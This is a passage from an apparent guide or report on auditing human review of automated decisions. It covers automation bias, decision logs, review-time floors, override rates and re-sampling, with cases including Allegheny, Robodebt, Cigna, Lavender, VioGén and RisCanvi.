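The evidence is weaker for cases where the tool overestimated the risk. Workers screened in 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged wrongly, which suggests that they recognised some of the false flags. However, in a second paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) used regression models on the data to compare wrongly flagged cases with unflagged cases of similar risk, and the flagged ones appeared more likely to be investigated. That would be a commission error, but there were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, so the researchers treat the result as only a hint of automation bias.

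The study cannot show that the workers noticed the errors. A worker who hears a frightening account on the phone may send the case for investigation whatever the score is, and so correct an error without knowing about it. The errors were also not random, since Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. They also found that, among cases with the same correct score, the odds that workers screened a case in were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated cases as for accurately scored ones. If workers had only recognized the wrong scores and corrected for them, they should have screened in both groups at about the same rate. The underestimated cases were probably more serious in ways that the tool did not measure.

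Workers may also have ignored some scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. If the Allegheny workers did the same, an error that produced a score of 12 would have done little harm even if nobody noticed it.

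The study doesn't give a catch rate either. Nobody investigated the cases that workers screened out, so nobody knows how many of those children were in danger, and even the corrected score was only a prediction.

The study does support the value of letting reviewers check the facts independently. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could reach the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, but they could not test these explanations separately. The last explanation is a concern for any office that has used AI for years, because its newer reviewers may never have decided a case without it.

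### Robodebt and the missing fortnights

In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used tax records to find supposed overpayments of benefits, the system often lacked the information needed to notice a failure. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual totals. When a recipient did not provide fortnightly details, the scheme divided the total evenly across the period and treated the average as the person's actual pay.

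Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their annual earnings are $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one). Using the average would produce an overpayment of $175 each fortnight and a debt of $2,275, even though the person owes nothing.

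An officer could not work out the real pay pattern from that file, because many patterns add up to $13,000. Payslips or bank statements would have shown which one was right, but the scheme left recipients to find them, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier. A reviewer can resolve this kind of failure only by asking someone.

The EDPS uses Robodebt as an example of reviewers with the wrong incentives, and says that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system. In one sense that is true, because an officer who knew how the figure was calculated could tell that it did not prove a debt, even without knowing what the person had earned. The right response was to hold the notice and ask for evidence. In a 2019 Federal Court case, the government accepted that the information before the decision-maker could not establish the debt.

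An auditor should record separately whether a reviewer could tell that a decision was wrong and whether they could tell that it lacked support. If a review screen offers only "approve" and "reverse", a reviewer who notices that support is missing but does not know what would provide it has no way to report the problem.

### Comparing what people checked with what they needed to check

Reviewers who have access to evidence of a fault may still miss it if they don't look. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) developed a way to measure how much of the necessary checking people do. They had 24 people supervise a simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid. When something broke, the aid named a cause, and participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it.

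The experimenters had worked out in advance which readings a person would need to confirm or reject each diagnosis. They could then calculate

checking score = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings.

If verifying a diagnosis requires four readings and a person opens three of them, the score is 75%. Opening irrelevant readings doesn't raise the score. This score meets Moray's demand for a standard of correct checking, at least for a task with a definite list of things to check.

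Participants who had encountered rare failures of the aid during training checked more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants (21%) followed it, and they tended to be the ones who had checked too little. The experiment showed that failure training improves checking, but there were too few errors to establish how many wrong decisions it prevents.

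The type of failure people meet in training also seems to matter. In another experiment, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of the 24 participants experience alarms that failed to sound. Those participants became better at catching missed alarms, but no better at checking diagnoses or rejecting wrong ones. An office that trained its reviewers on missing pages could not assume that they would also start checking dates on old records. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of doctors' decision support, notes that attempts to counter automation bias, including exposure to failures, have had little success.

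A person with a high checking score may still not take in what they open. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) used a similar simulation with 56 engineering students, 42 of whom had an aid. The experimenters told those 42 that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the software could record which readings the student had opened.

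After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. This comparison group showed that trained people could diagnose the fault from the available readings, which is what the independent expert checks in an information audit.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people discount evidence that contradicts the aid, while others look at it without taking it in. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept their usual pace.

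### What the decision record has to contain

Most organisations could not carry out an information audit on last year's cases, because their records hold the outcome and little else. Five fields would make it possible:

| Field | Example from the benefits office | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inputs | Four-page form, specialist's letter, three payslips | What the decision should have rested on |
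| Received inputs | Three pages of the form, the letter, three payslips | What was missing |
| Version | Payslips as stored on 2 March, with the software version | What the evidence was at the time |
| What the screen displayed | Summary, recommendation, "previous claims: 0" | What the reviewer could see without searching |
| What the reviewer opened | Summary and payslips, but not the letter | Which evidence the reviewer could have read |

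The record of received inputs has to distinguish a true zero from a failed query. If a failed query appears on the screen as 0, a log that copies only that value will not show that the query failed.

The Allegheny study shows why the other fields matter. The researchers could compare displayed and correct scores only because the county had kept the displayed ones, since neither they nor the county could recreate the fault afterwards. Some mismatches were not errors, but arose because the recalculation used later information. For example, the person named as the perpetrator in a report might change as a case developed. Storing the version of each input lets an auditor distinguish a score that was wrong when displayed from one that was out of date by the time of the audit.

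A log can look complete and still lack the information an auditor needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) considers what a record must contain to establish whether a person was able to intervene. A bare log might show that a system took an action at 10:42 and had permission to do so, but not whether anyone had the authority to stop the action at that moment, or enough time. Janssen argues that a record can settle such a question only if it labels events in the relevant terms and captures the relation between them on which the answer depends. Making the log tamper-proof does not supply those labels or that relation.

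If the benefits office has a genuine copy of the specialist's letter and a genuine record of the reviewer's approval, an auditor still can't tell whether the letter reached the file before the approval or a week later. The record has to show whether the letter was in the file when the reviewer approved the decision.

Janssen's argument is conceptual. Janssen plans to compare how well expert panels answer such questions from bare and enriched logs, but has no results yet. Janssen also accepts that a well-structured record can be false or incomplete, and that it will miss information people carry from one screen to another. A reviewer who calls a colleague about a claim may make a better decision than one would expect from the log.

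Recording what reviewers open is practical in office software. *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based personnel selection, logged the time participants spent at each level of detail, their clicks and the pages they visited. In one task, participants warned about system errors averaged 22 clicks in the detailed part of the second level, compared with 12 in the control group, though individuals varied widely.

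### Would more information always help?

Giving reviewers all the available information may not be enough for them to catch failures, because they may struggle to use it. Call workers in Allegheny County already had access to hundreds of data elements before the county introduced the score. The county adopted the tool because the workers found it hard to use so much data systematically.

Showing workers the inputs behind each score would have been a more modest step, but De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether it would have helped. Workers might have noticed a false zero and discovered the fault. But they might also have trusted the listed inputs, stopped opening the original records, and so missed more cases that the score underestimated.

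Explanations carry a similar risk. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments using machine-learning recommendations. The clinicians' choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation. The explanation gave them no independent evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

People also tend to skip steps when checks are longer, although the effect can be small. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with an aid completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a diagnosis took two readings to verify, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. These students had trained for hours, so the drop might be larger in an office with a long queue.

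It therefore makes sense to show reviewers whether the evidence is complete before giving them more of it. But an office can issue too many warnings. Suppose 1,500 of the benefits office's 10,000 files lack an expected document, but the gap leads to a wrong recommendation in only 100 of them. If every gap triggers a warning, 14 out of 15 will be about gaps that caused no error, and reviewers will soon learn to click past the warnings. If the office warns only about missing documents that could change the outcome, and this cuts the warnings to 300 while still covering those 100 files, one warning in three will flag a wrong recommendation.

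Privacy also limits what reviewers should see. They might catch a few more errors if they could read every claimant's full medical history and bank statements, but thousands of people whose claims were in order would lose their privacy. EU data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. A line such as "specialist's letter: expected, not received" shows that evidence is missing while revealing much less about the claimant, and a reviewer who needs the letter can then ask for it.

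The audit log should also be limited. Saving a picture of every screen would create a second store of sensitive data, so an office may do better to record which version of each document appeared and protect the old versions as it does the originals. Logging what reviewers open is also a form of staff surveillance, and the log can become misleading if managers reward reviewers for opening many documents, because reviewers can open every document without reading any.

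## What does the time spent on a decision show?

If a reviewer spends too little time on a decision to have read the evidence, they can't have really reviewed it. However long they spend, the time alone doesn't prove that they did.

A very short review time shows that the reviewer did not read the file, but the office still has to ask whether the decision required it, because some cases depend on a single fact. If the rules exclude anyone under 16 and the claimant is 12, ten seconds is enough.

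Time-to-decision leaves out the time a case spends in a queue, which matters more when an AI agent can keep acting until somebody looks.

### Is there enough time to read the files?

An office can calculate how much time its reviewers have for each claim before it measures anyone. The invented benefits office has five reviewers who each work 7 hours a day for 20 days a month. That gives them 42,000 minutes for 10,000 claims, or 4.2 minutes per claim.

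Suppose the average file has 1,500 words. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review, which combined 190 studies of reading speed, put the average for adults silently reading English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a file takes about 6.3 minutes. If the reviewers did nothing else all month, they could read at most two thirds of the files, and reading all of them would take more than seven people. Even at 300 words a minute, near the top of Brysbaert's normal range, a file would take 5 minutes and the team still could not read them all, so the office cannot truthfully claim that a person reads every file.

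A good reviewer may not need to read every word, because a ten-page medical report may have only one paragraph that matters. Word counts are good for checking a staffing plan, but to judge actual reviews, an office should time competent people doing the work.

### Setting a floor for each type of case

The 10,000 claims might be 6,000 renewals averaging 700 words and 4,000 new claims averaging 2,700. The office could set a minimum credible time for each type by taking 60 past files of that type, some with faults, whose correct outcomes it knows. Three experienced people who don't know the outcomes would then decide each file on the ordinary screen while the software times them.

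The office discards any review in which the expert got the answer wrong. It also discards any in which the expert skipped a document that the decision depended on, because an expert can correctly approve a sound case without reading it. It then sets the time floor so that 5% of the remaining reviews fall below it.

| Type of case | Files a month | Average expert time | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 6,000 | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |
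| New claim | 4,000 | 8.5 minutes | 4 minutes |

A single minimum review time for the whole office would not work. Most proper reviews of renewals would look too short against a four-minute minimum, and almost any review of a new claim would pass a one-minute minimum. The expert averages also give a better staffing estimate than the word count. Proper review of this mix of cases takes 49,000 minutes a month, so the office needs six reviewers but has five.

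Some proper reviews will be faster than the floor, so one quick decision is weak evidence against a reviewer. The share of quick decisions is much stronger evidence. If everyone reviewed new claims as the experts did, about 5% of decisions would fall below the four-minute floor. If 35% do, fast but proper reviewing is unlikely to be the only explanation. The floor is approximate because only nine of the 180 expert reviews (5%) fell below it, so the office should round it down if in doubt.

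### Measuring active time from logs

Most case software records when a reviewer opened a file and when they decided. The difference is elapsed time, which includes coffee breaks. To estimate active time, the software also has to log what happens in between, such as opening a document, scrolling, typing or switching to another window. The office can then add up the gaps between events, counting each gap only up to a limit:

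active time = sum of min(gap between events, limit)

Suppose a reviewer opens a file, opens a scan 20 seconds later and scrolls 50 seconds after that. After 13 minutes of inactivity, the reviewer scrolls again, then approves the decision 20 seconds later. The elapsed time is 14.5 minutes. If each gap between actions counts for at most two minutes, the active time is 3.5 minutes. If the limit is 30 seconds, the active time is 1 minute 40 seconds.

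The limit makes a large difference, and a short one can penalise people for reading. A screen of 400 words takes 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and the reader may not touch the mouse in that time. The limit should therefore be at least as long as the fullest screen takes to read. An office that wants to show that a review was too short should use elapsed time, which is the more generous measure. If even elapsed time is below the floor, the review was too short under any limit.

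Batch approvals can make the logged times meaningless. If a reviewer ticks 50 cases and presses "approve" once after ten seconds, the software might record ten seconds for each case, or ten for one and zero for the rest. The office should record that the cases were approved together and divide the time by the number of cases, which gives an average of 0.2 seconds per case.

Reviewers also work outside the system. Someone who read a printed copy in the morning and entered the decision in the afternoon will appear to have decided in seconds. Adding up all the time the reviewer had the file open helps a little, but the office also needs to observe a few reviewers and compare what they do with what the software records. Hospitals have the same problem when they use record-system logs to measure doctors' work, and a 2020 review by Rule, Chiang and Hribar found that few studies had checked such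 measures against direct observation.

Averaging can make even accurate times misleading. If the five reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of 7,000 files and 12.8 minutes on each of the other 3,000, the average is 4.2 minutes, as the staffing plan predicts, but the median is 30 seconds. A report should therefore give the share of decisions below the floor for each type of case, and preferably the whole distribution.

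### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

The best-known dispute about review time concerns the US health insurer Cigna and its PXDX system, short for "procedure to diagnosis". ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum investigated the system in March 2023. PXDX checks whether the diagnosis code on a bill is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the test or procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial. Many US states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

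According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about five words. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

In a follow-up, ProPublica attributed the 1.2-second figure to internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, but neither article shows the calculation. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly* that Cigna's spreadsheets from early 2022 assigned a "handle time" to each kind of task. The company said this was the average time its doctors took, while Debby Day, a former medical director, said it was the maximum they were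 supposed to take. If the 1.2 seconds came from a handle time, it could be the time doctors were allowed rather than the time they spent on those 300,000 decisions.

The number of denials gives a rougher estimate of the time spent per claim, without relying on handle times. One doctor's total in the spreadsheet for January and February 2022 was 121,000. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had an average of at most 9.5 seconds per claim. Former Cigna doctors said the spreadsheet's counts were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them.

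Cigna says that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that it uses simple code matching without algorithms or AI. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company called the 1.2-second allegation inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

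If a reviewer only needs to compare two codes, a doctor who knows the policy by heart might do it in 9.5 seconds, though probably not in 1.2. But the codes may not be enough to judge a claim. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test as medically unnecessary, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. If the first doctor saw only the codes, as the former employees' account implies, spending longer on them would not have revealed the mistake.

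The dispute is now in court in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in California in which the plaintiffs say that doctors rubber-stamped the software's denials. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but allowed two others to continue, one for breach of the duty to act in members' interests and one under California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The timetable both sides proposed in August, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request, and the court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. The court has not ruled on how long the doctors spent on the denials.

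### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the Israeli military used it to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the military knew from a sample check that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

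The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The 20-second figure comes from officers' recollections, which are weaker evidence than a log. If the officers are right, their check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to a militant group. The 20 seconds may have been only the last step of a longer process if the military is right about the independent examination. Outsiders would need the records of individual decisions to check either account.

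### Does a shortage of time make people rely more on AI?

Experiments suggest that people are more likely to catch an AI's errors when they have more time, although few of these experiments resemble case review. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked people to predict students' results with help from an AI system, and gave them between 10 and 25 seconds for each student. When the AI was wrong, participants were more likely to disagree with it if they had more time. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the recommendation and need time to move away from it.

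The effect of time pressure probably varies between people. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles and found that their use of AI assistance depended on both time pressure and how prone they were to over-rely on the AI. A deadline could therefore harm some reviewers' work much more than others'.

The best evidence from real work is a study of US patent examiners, which did not involve AI. Examiners get less time per application each time they are promoted, and Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that with less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. Granting an application is easier than rejecting it, because examiners have to explain a rejection.

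Time pressure may thus push people towards whichever decision takes the least work. Cigna told Rucker and Armstrong that approving a claim was far quicker than denying it, but another former medical director there said denials were quicker because nurses had already drafted the wording. In the benefits office, if a reviewer can accept the AI's recommendation with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, time pressure will favour accepting it.

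### Looking at evidence without taking it in

More time won't help if the reviewer looks at the evidence without taking it in. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, most of the students whom the aid misled had opened all the necessary readings, but it takes eye-tracking rather than clicks to show where a person looked.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of airline pilots during a one-hour flight in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots often failed to notice when the automation changed mode. Sometimes they looked at the display that showed the mode but did not process the information deeply enough to understand what the aircraft would do next.

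Radiologists can also look straight at something and miss it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for nodules. Twenty did not see the gorilla, and 12 of those had looked directly at it. Missing the gorilla was not a failure at their assigned task, but a reviewer may not be looking for a missing page either.

How long someone looks at a fault gives a clue to why they missed it. In a small 1978 study of missed lung nodules, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody attributed about 30% of the misses to never looking near the nodule and 25% to looking too briefly to recognise it. In the other 45%, the radiologist looked long enough but decided nothing was wrong. Extra time might help with the first two kinds of miss, but the third calls for better judgement or clearer evidence.

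### What happens when time becomes a target

Managers who measure time are tempted to set targets for it. The Cigna spreadsheets that Rucker and Armstrong describe gave each medical director a score, which the reporters reconstructed as

score = (cases decided × time allotted per case) ÷ time worked,

adding up the top line over all types of case. The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors. Managers put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that she could lose her job if she failed. She said that her slower reviews were catching nurses' errors, including a request for a hip scan recorded as a neck scan. Cigna disputes that the figure was a productivity score, says the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet is inaccurate, and denies that it tied doctors' pay to handle time.

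The same formula does not include accuracy, and it would lower the scores of careful reviewers in the benefits office. A reviewer who has 4.2 minutes per file but spends 6.25 minutes reading each one in full would score 67%, while a colleague who approves every file after one minute would score 420%.

A minimum review time can lengthen the recorded times without improving the reviews. If the office announces that no new claim should take less than four minutes, a reviewer under pressure can open the file, answer emails until the four minutes have passed, and then click "approve". English hospitals had a target to move patients out of the emergency department within four hours, and Locker and Mason (2005) found a peak in departures just before the limit. The office should look for a similar peak just after four minutes, particularly if reviewers spend about as long on a 1,000-word file as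 on a 5,000-word one.

Managers can more safely use the floor to judge the workload than to discipline individuals. If a third of decisions fall below it, they should first check whether reviewers had enough time. They can also test whether longer reviews are better. If the median review time rises from two minutes to five and the catch rate stays at 27%, the extra time has not helped claimants.

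### Combining time with other measurements

Decision times are more informative when the office compares them across cases of different difficulty. Suppose two reviewers handle the same mix of claims and both average 4.2 minutes. One spends 4.2 minutes on every claim, while the other spends 1.2 minutes on renewals and 8.7 on new claims, which is much closer to the experts' pattern. The first reviewer may be giving each claim a set amount of time regardless of its difficulty. Since the students who caught the aid's error had slowed down, an office could also check whether reviewers take longer over files that contain a contradiction.

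The most experienced reviewer often gets the hardest files, so the office can compare reviewers fairly only if it assigns cases at random or compares cases of the same type. If all five reviewers fall below the floor equally often, the likely cause is the workload or the screen. If only one does, the office should talk to that person, who may be reading paper copies.

The most useful combination is time with seeded failures. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends recording both accuracy and speed whenever an organisation plants anomalies. If the benefits office planted 100 detectable faults, it might get this result:

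| Time on the case | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the floor | 1 | 34 |
| At or above the floor | 35 | 30 |

The 36% catch rate does not distinguish between two problems. In 34 cases, the reviewer spent too little time to review the file, so the office should look at workload and habits. For the other 30 misses, the office needs the log of what reviewers opened. If the log shows that they never opened the relevant evidence in 6 of those cases, then in the other 24 they opened it, had enough time and still missed the wrong decision. Another minute per file would probably make little difference in those 24 cases.

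## What can be learned from ordinary decisions, without planting failures?

An office can learn a good deal about its reviewers from decisions they have already made. The override rate is the easiest figure to produce, since most case software can calculate it from stored records, and it is often the only figure outsiders see.

### Three public override rates

Poland's employment service used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Clerks could accept or refuse each profile. Early statistics cited in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, show that they overrode the software in just under 1 case in 100. Most clerks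 lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors.

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines her police protection. Eticas is an organisation that audits algorithms. Its *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the ministry's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Elsewhere, the audit gives 95% as the share of officers who left the score alone, which is a different statistic because an officer can keep most scores and still change a few.

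Officials still put the figure at about 95% ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Spain has since introduced a new protocol in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the rate may have changed.

Prisons in Catalonia use RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, whether an inmate will reoffend. Staff enter up to 43 risk factors, the software produces a risk level, and about a hundred "validators" decide whether that level fits. Jordi Camps, a Catalan justice official, said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators' conclusions matched the software's risk level "in 95% of cases, if not more". He was estimating and gave no count of cases.

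An override rate also leaves out everyone the system never scored. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, so validators had no valid assessment to correct.

### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

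Like the benefits office's approval figures, a 95% agreement rate could mean that the system is accurate or that reviewers seldom check its decisions. Martínez Cristóbal, of Rey Juan Carlos University in Madrid, argues that automation bias has led professionals using VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. He may be right, but the agreement rates cannot establish it.

A change in how often reviewers accept the AI's decisions can be better evidence of how carefully they check than the rate itself. Eticas cites a report that officers relied more on VioGén's scores when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. There was no obvious reason for the scores to become more accurate just as the police became busier, so it is more likely that officers checked them less.

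The EDPS recommends that an organisation presume a system is deciding on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations. That is a sensible default, since the organisation is in the best position to show otherwise. Green (2022) goes further in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. After surveying 41 policies, he concludes that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies require. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and a 95% agreement rate would not be such evidence.

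The rules on overrides also affect the rate. Eticas says that officers can raise a VioGén score but not lower it. If so, the 95% includes cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but could not lower it.

If an office knows from another source how often its system is wrong, the override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 20% of the AI's decisions are wrong and reviewers change 5% of all decisions, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors, even if every change was justified.

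RisCanvi shows both the use of this ceiling and its main difficulty. According to official figures from 2014, it had rated 77% of the inmates who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. Of the inmates it rated medium or high risk, 82% did not reoffend. (AlgorithmWatch describes the 77% as the share of inmates rated medium or high risk who reoffended, which is impossible if 82% of them did not. Martínez Garay stresses the difference between these two measures in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia* (2016).) Together, the official figures imply that about 11% of the inmates reoffended and about 41% of the ratings turned out wrong. If validators changed 5% of ratings, they corrected at most about an eighth of the wrong ones.

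A rating can turn out wrong without anyone having made a mistake. An inmate with a one-in-five chance of reoffending may deserve a medium rating, and will probably not reoffend. Whether an inmate reoffended is therefore a poor measure of the validators' judgment, because they had to decide on the evidence available at the time.

### The right number of changes to the wrong cases

An override rate equal to the system's error rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching the errors, though a manager might assume it is a good sign. In the invented benefits office, 200 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, so a reviewer who made no mistakes would override 2% of recommendations. The table shows how differently reviewers with that rate can perform.

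| What reviewers do | Wrong recommendations reversed | Correct recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Change exactly the right 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Change 200, of which 54 are wrong | 54 | 146 | 292 |
| Change 200 at random | 4 | 196 | 392 |

Every claim is either paid or refused, so reversing a correct recommendation creates an error. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are justified. The reviewers in the third row have the ideal override rate and a catch rate of 27%, but claimants would be better off if these reviewers approved every recommendation.

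Unjustified changes can do serious harm. In a case described by del Pozo Pérez (2023), VioGén rated a woman's risk as "low" and Civil Guard officers reduced it to "not appreciated" without making further enquiries. In 2020, Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for the poor protection she had received. (This is hard to square with what Eticas says about lowering scores, though the rule may have changed between the two.)

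An override may also fail to undo the harm. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports of cases where staff lowered a high RisCanvi score and gave their reasons, but prosecutors still used the original score to oppose the inmate's release.

### Deciding a random sample again

To find out which changes were justified and which errors got through, the office needs someone to decide a sample of the claims again. It could draw 500 at random from the month's 10,000. Reviewers will have approved the AI's decision on nearly all of them, and the failures they missed are among those approvals. The office should draw the sample after the reviewers have finished, because they may take more care over claims they know someone will check.

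Experienced staff then decide each claim without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The office also has to hide the AI's summary, the first reviewer's notes and any later letter that reveals the outcome. If the experienced staff could see the recommendation, it might mislead them too, as the aid's wrong diagnosis misled many students in the life-support simulation.

The fresh reviewers should have the fullest evidence the office can find, including original scans. If their file is missing the same page as the first reviewer's, they will probably repeat the mistake. An information audit can later establish which failures the first reviewer could have detected.

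The office can then compare the three answers. For claims where the AI recommended refusal, there are four possible results:

| First reviewer | Fresh decision | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | Sound decision |
| Refuse | Pay | Missed failure |
| Pay | Pay | Caught failure |
| Pay | Refuse | False alarm |

The meanings are only probable because competent people sometimes disagree. If the rules leave room for judgement and two careful reviewers would differ on 4% of claims, a sample of 500 would produce about 20 such disagreements, compared with about 7 missed failures. A third person should examine every disagreement, without knowing which decision came first, and judge whether the rules allow both decisions. The office can also have two people decide some claims afresh, to see how often they disagree with each other.

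At the experts' average of 4.9 minutes a claim, 500 claims take about 41 hours, or six working days for one person. Examining the disagreements takes longer.

### What overrides, complaints and appeals leave out

Examining only the cases that have already attracted attention would save those six days, but it would leave out the failures nobody noticed. If the benefits office audited only its 54 overrides, it would find that all 54 were justified and might conclude that its reviewers were excellent, without learning anything about the 146 failures they approved.

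Complaints and appeals reveal a biased sample of missed failures. Suppose that 100 of the 146 wrong decisions that reviewers missed refuse people who qualify, and the other 46 pay people who don't. People who are wrongly paid rarely appeal. If appeals overturn 20 of the 100 refusals, the office knows of 54 failures that its reviewers caught and 20 that they missed. It could report a catch rate of 54 out of 74, or 73%, when the true rate is 27%.

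The share of people who appeal can be very small. The US health policy organisation KFF examined requests for advance approval of treatment under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health scheme for older people. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused about 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those. Insurers therefore reversed just under one refusal in ten, but the appeals cannot show how many of the unchallenged refusals were also wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it would be a mistake to apply the 80% to everyone else. (These figures cover refusals of every kind, whether or not software played a part.)

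A lack of appeals may mean only that people cannot appeal. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Poland's profiling tool denied unemployed people the right to appeal, so the employment service could not treat the lack of appeals as approval.

Starting from the worst outcomes creates a different bias, because it can make a score look less informative than it is. The Star reports that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the victims had been scored as negligible or low risk. Eticas's figures for 2021 put about 87% of all active cases in those two categories, so if the score had no relation to danger, about 85 of the 98 victims should have been in them. The comparison is rough, because women's scores change over time and the killings cover a longer period, but it suggests that the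 score carries some information.

The 55 deaths also don't show how many officers could have recognised the danger. To find out without hindsight bias, an auditor would have to use the method of an information audit. Experienced officers would assess the files from those cases, mixed with files of women who had the same scores but were not attacked, without being told the outcomes.

Successful appeals still give the office confirmed failures with little extra work, often along with evidence that was missing from the original file. Twenty successful appeals mean that reviewers missed at least 20 errors, unless some succeeded only because the claimant's circumstances had changed. If eight of the 20 involve the same missing medical form, the office has found a fault to repair. If reversals rise suddenly after a software update, the office has reason to investigate the update.

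The office should record why each appeal succeeded. If the appeal panel reached a different decision on the same evidence, the reviewer could probably have reached it too. If the claimant supplied a letter that the office had never received, the problem is how the office collects evidence. A failed appeal is weaker evidence about the reviewer's decision, particularly if the person hearing the appeal relies on the same incomplete file or can see the AI's recommendation.

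### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The people who decide claims afresh will miss some errors too, so their findings won't be a complete list. The office can estimate how many errors they missed by having two of them check the same claims separately. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

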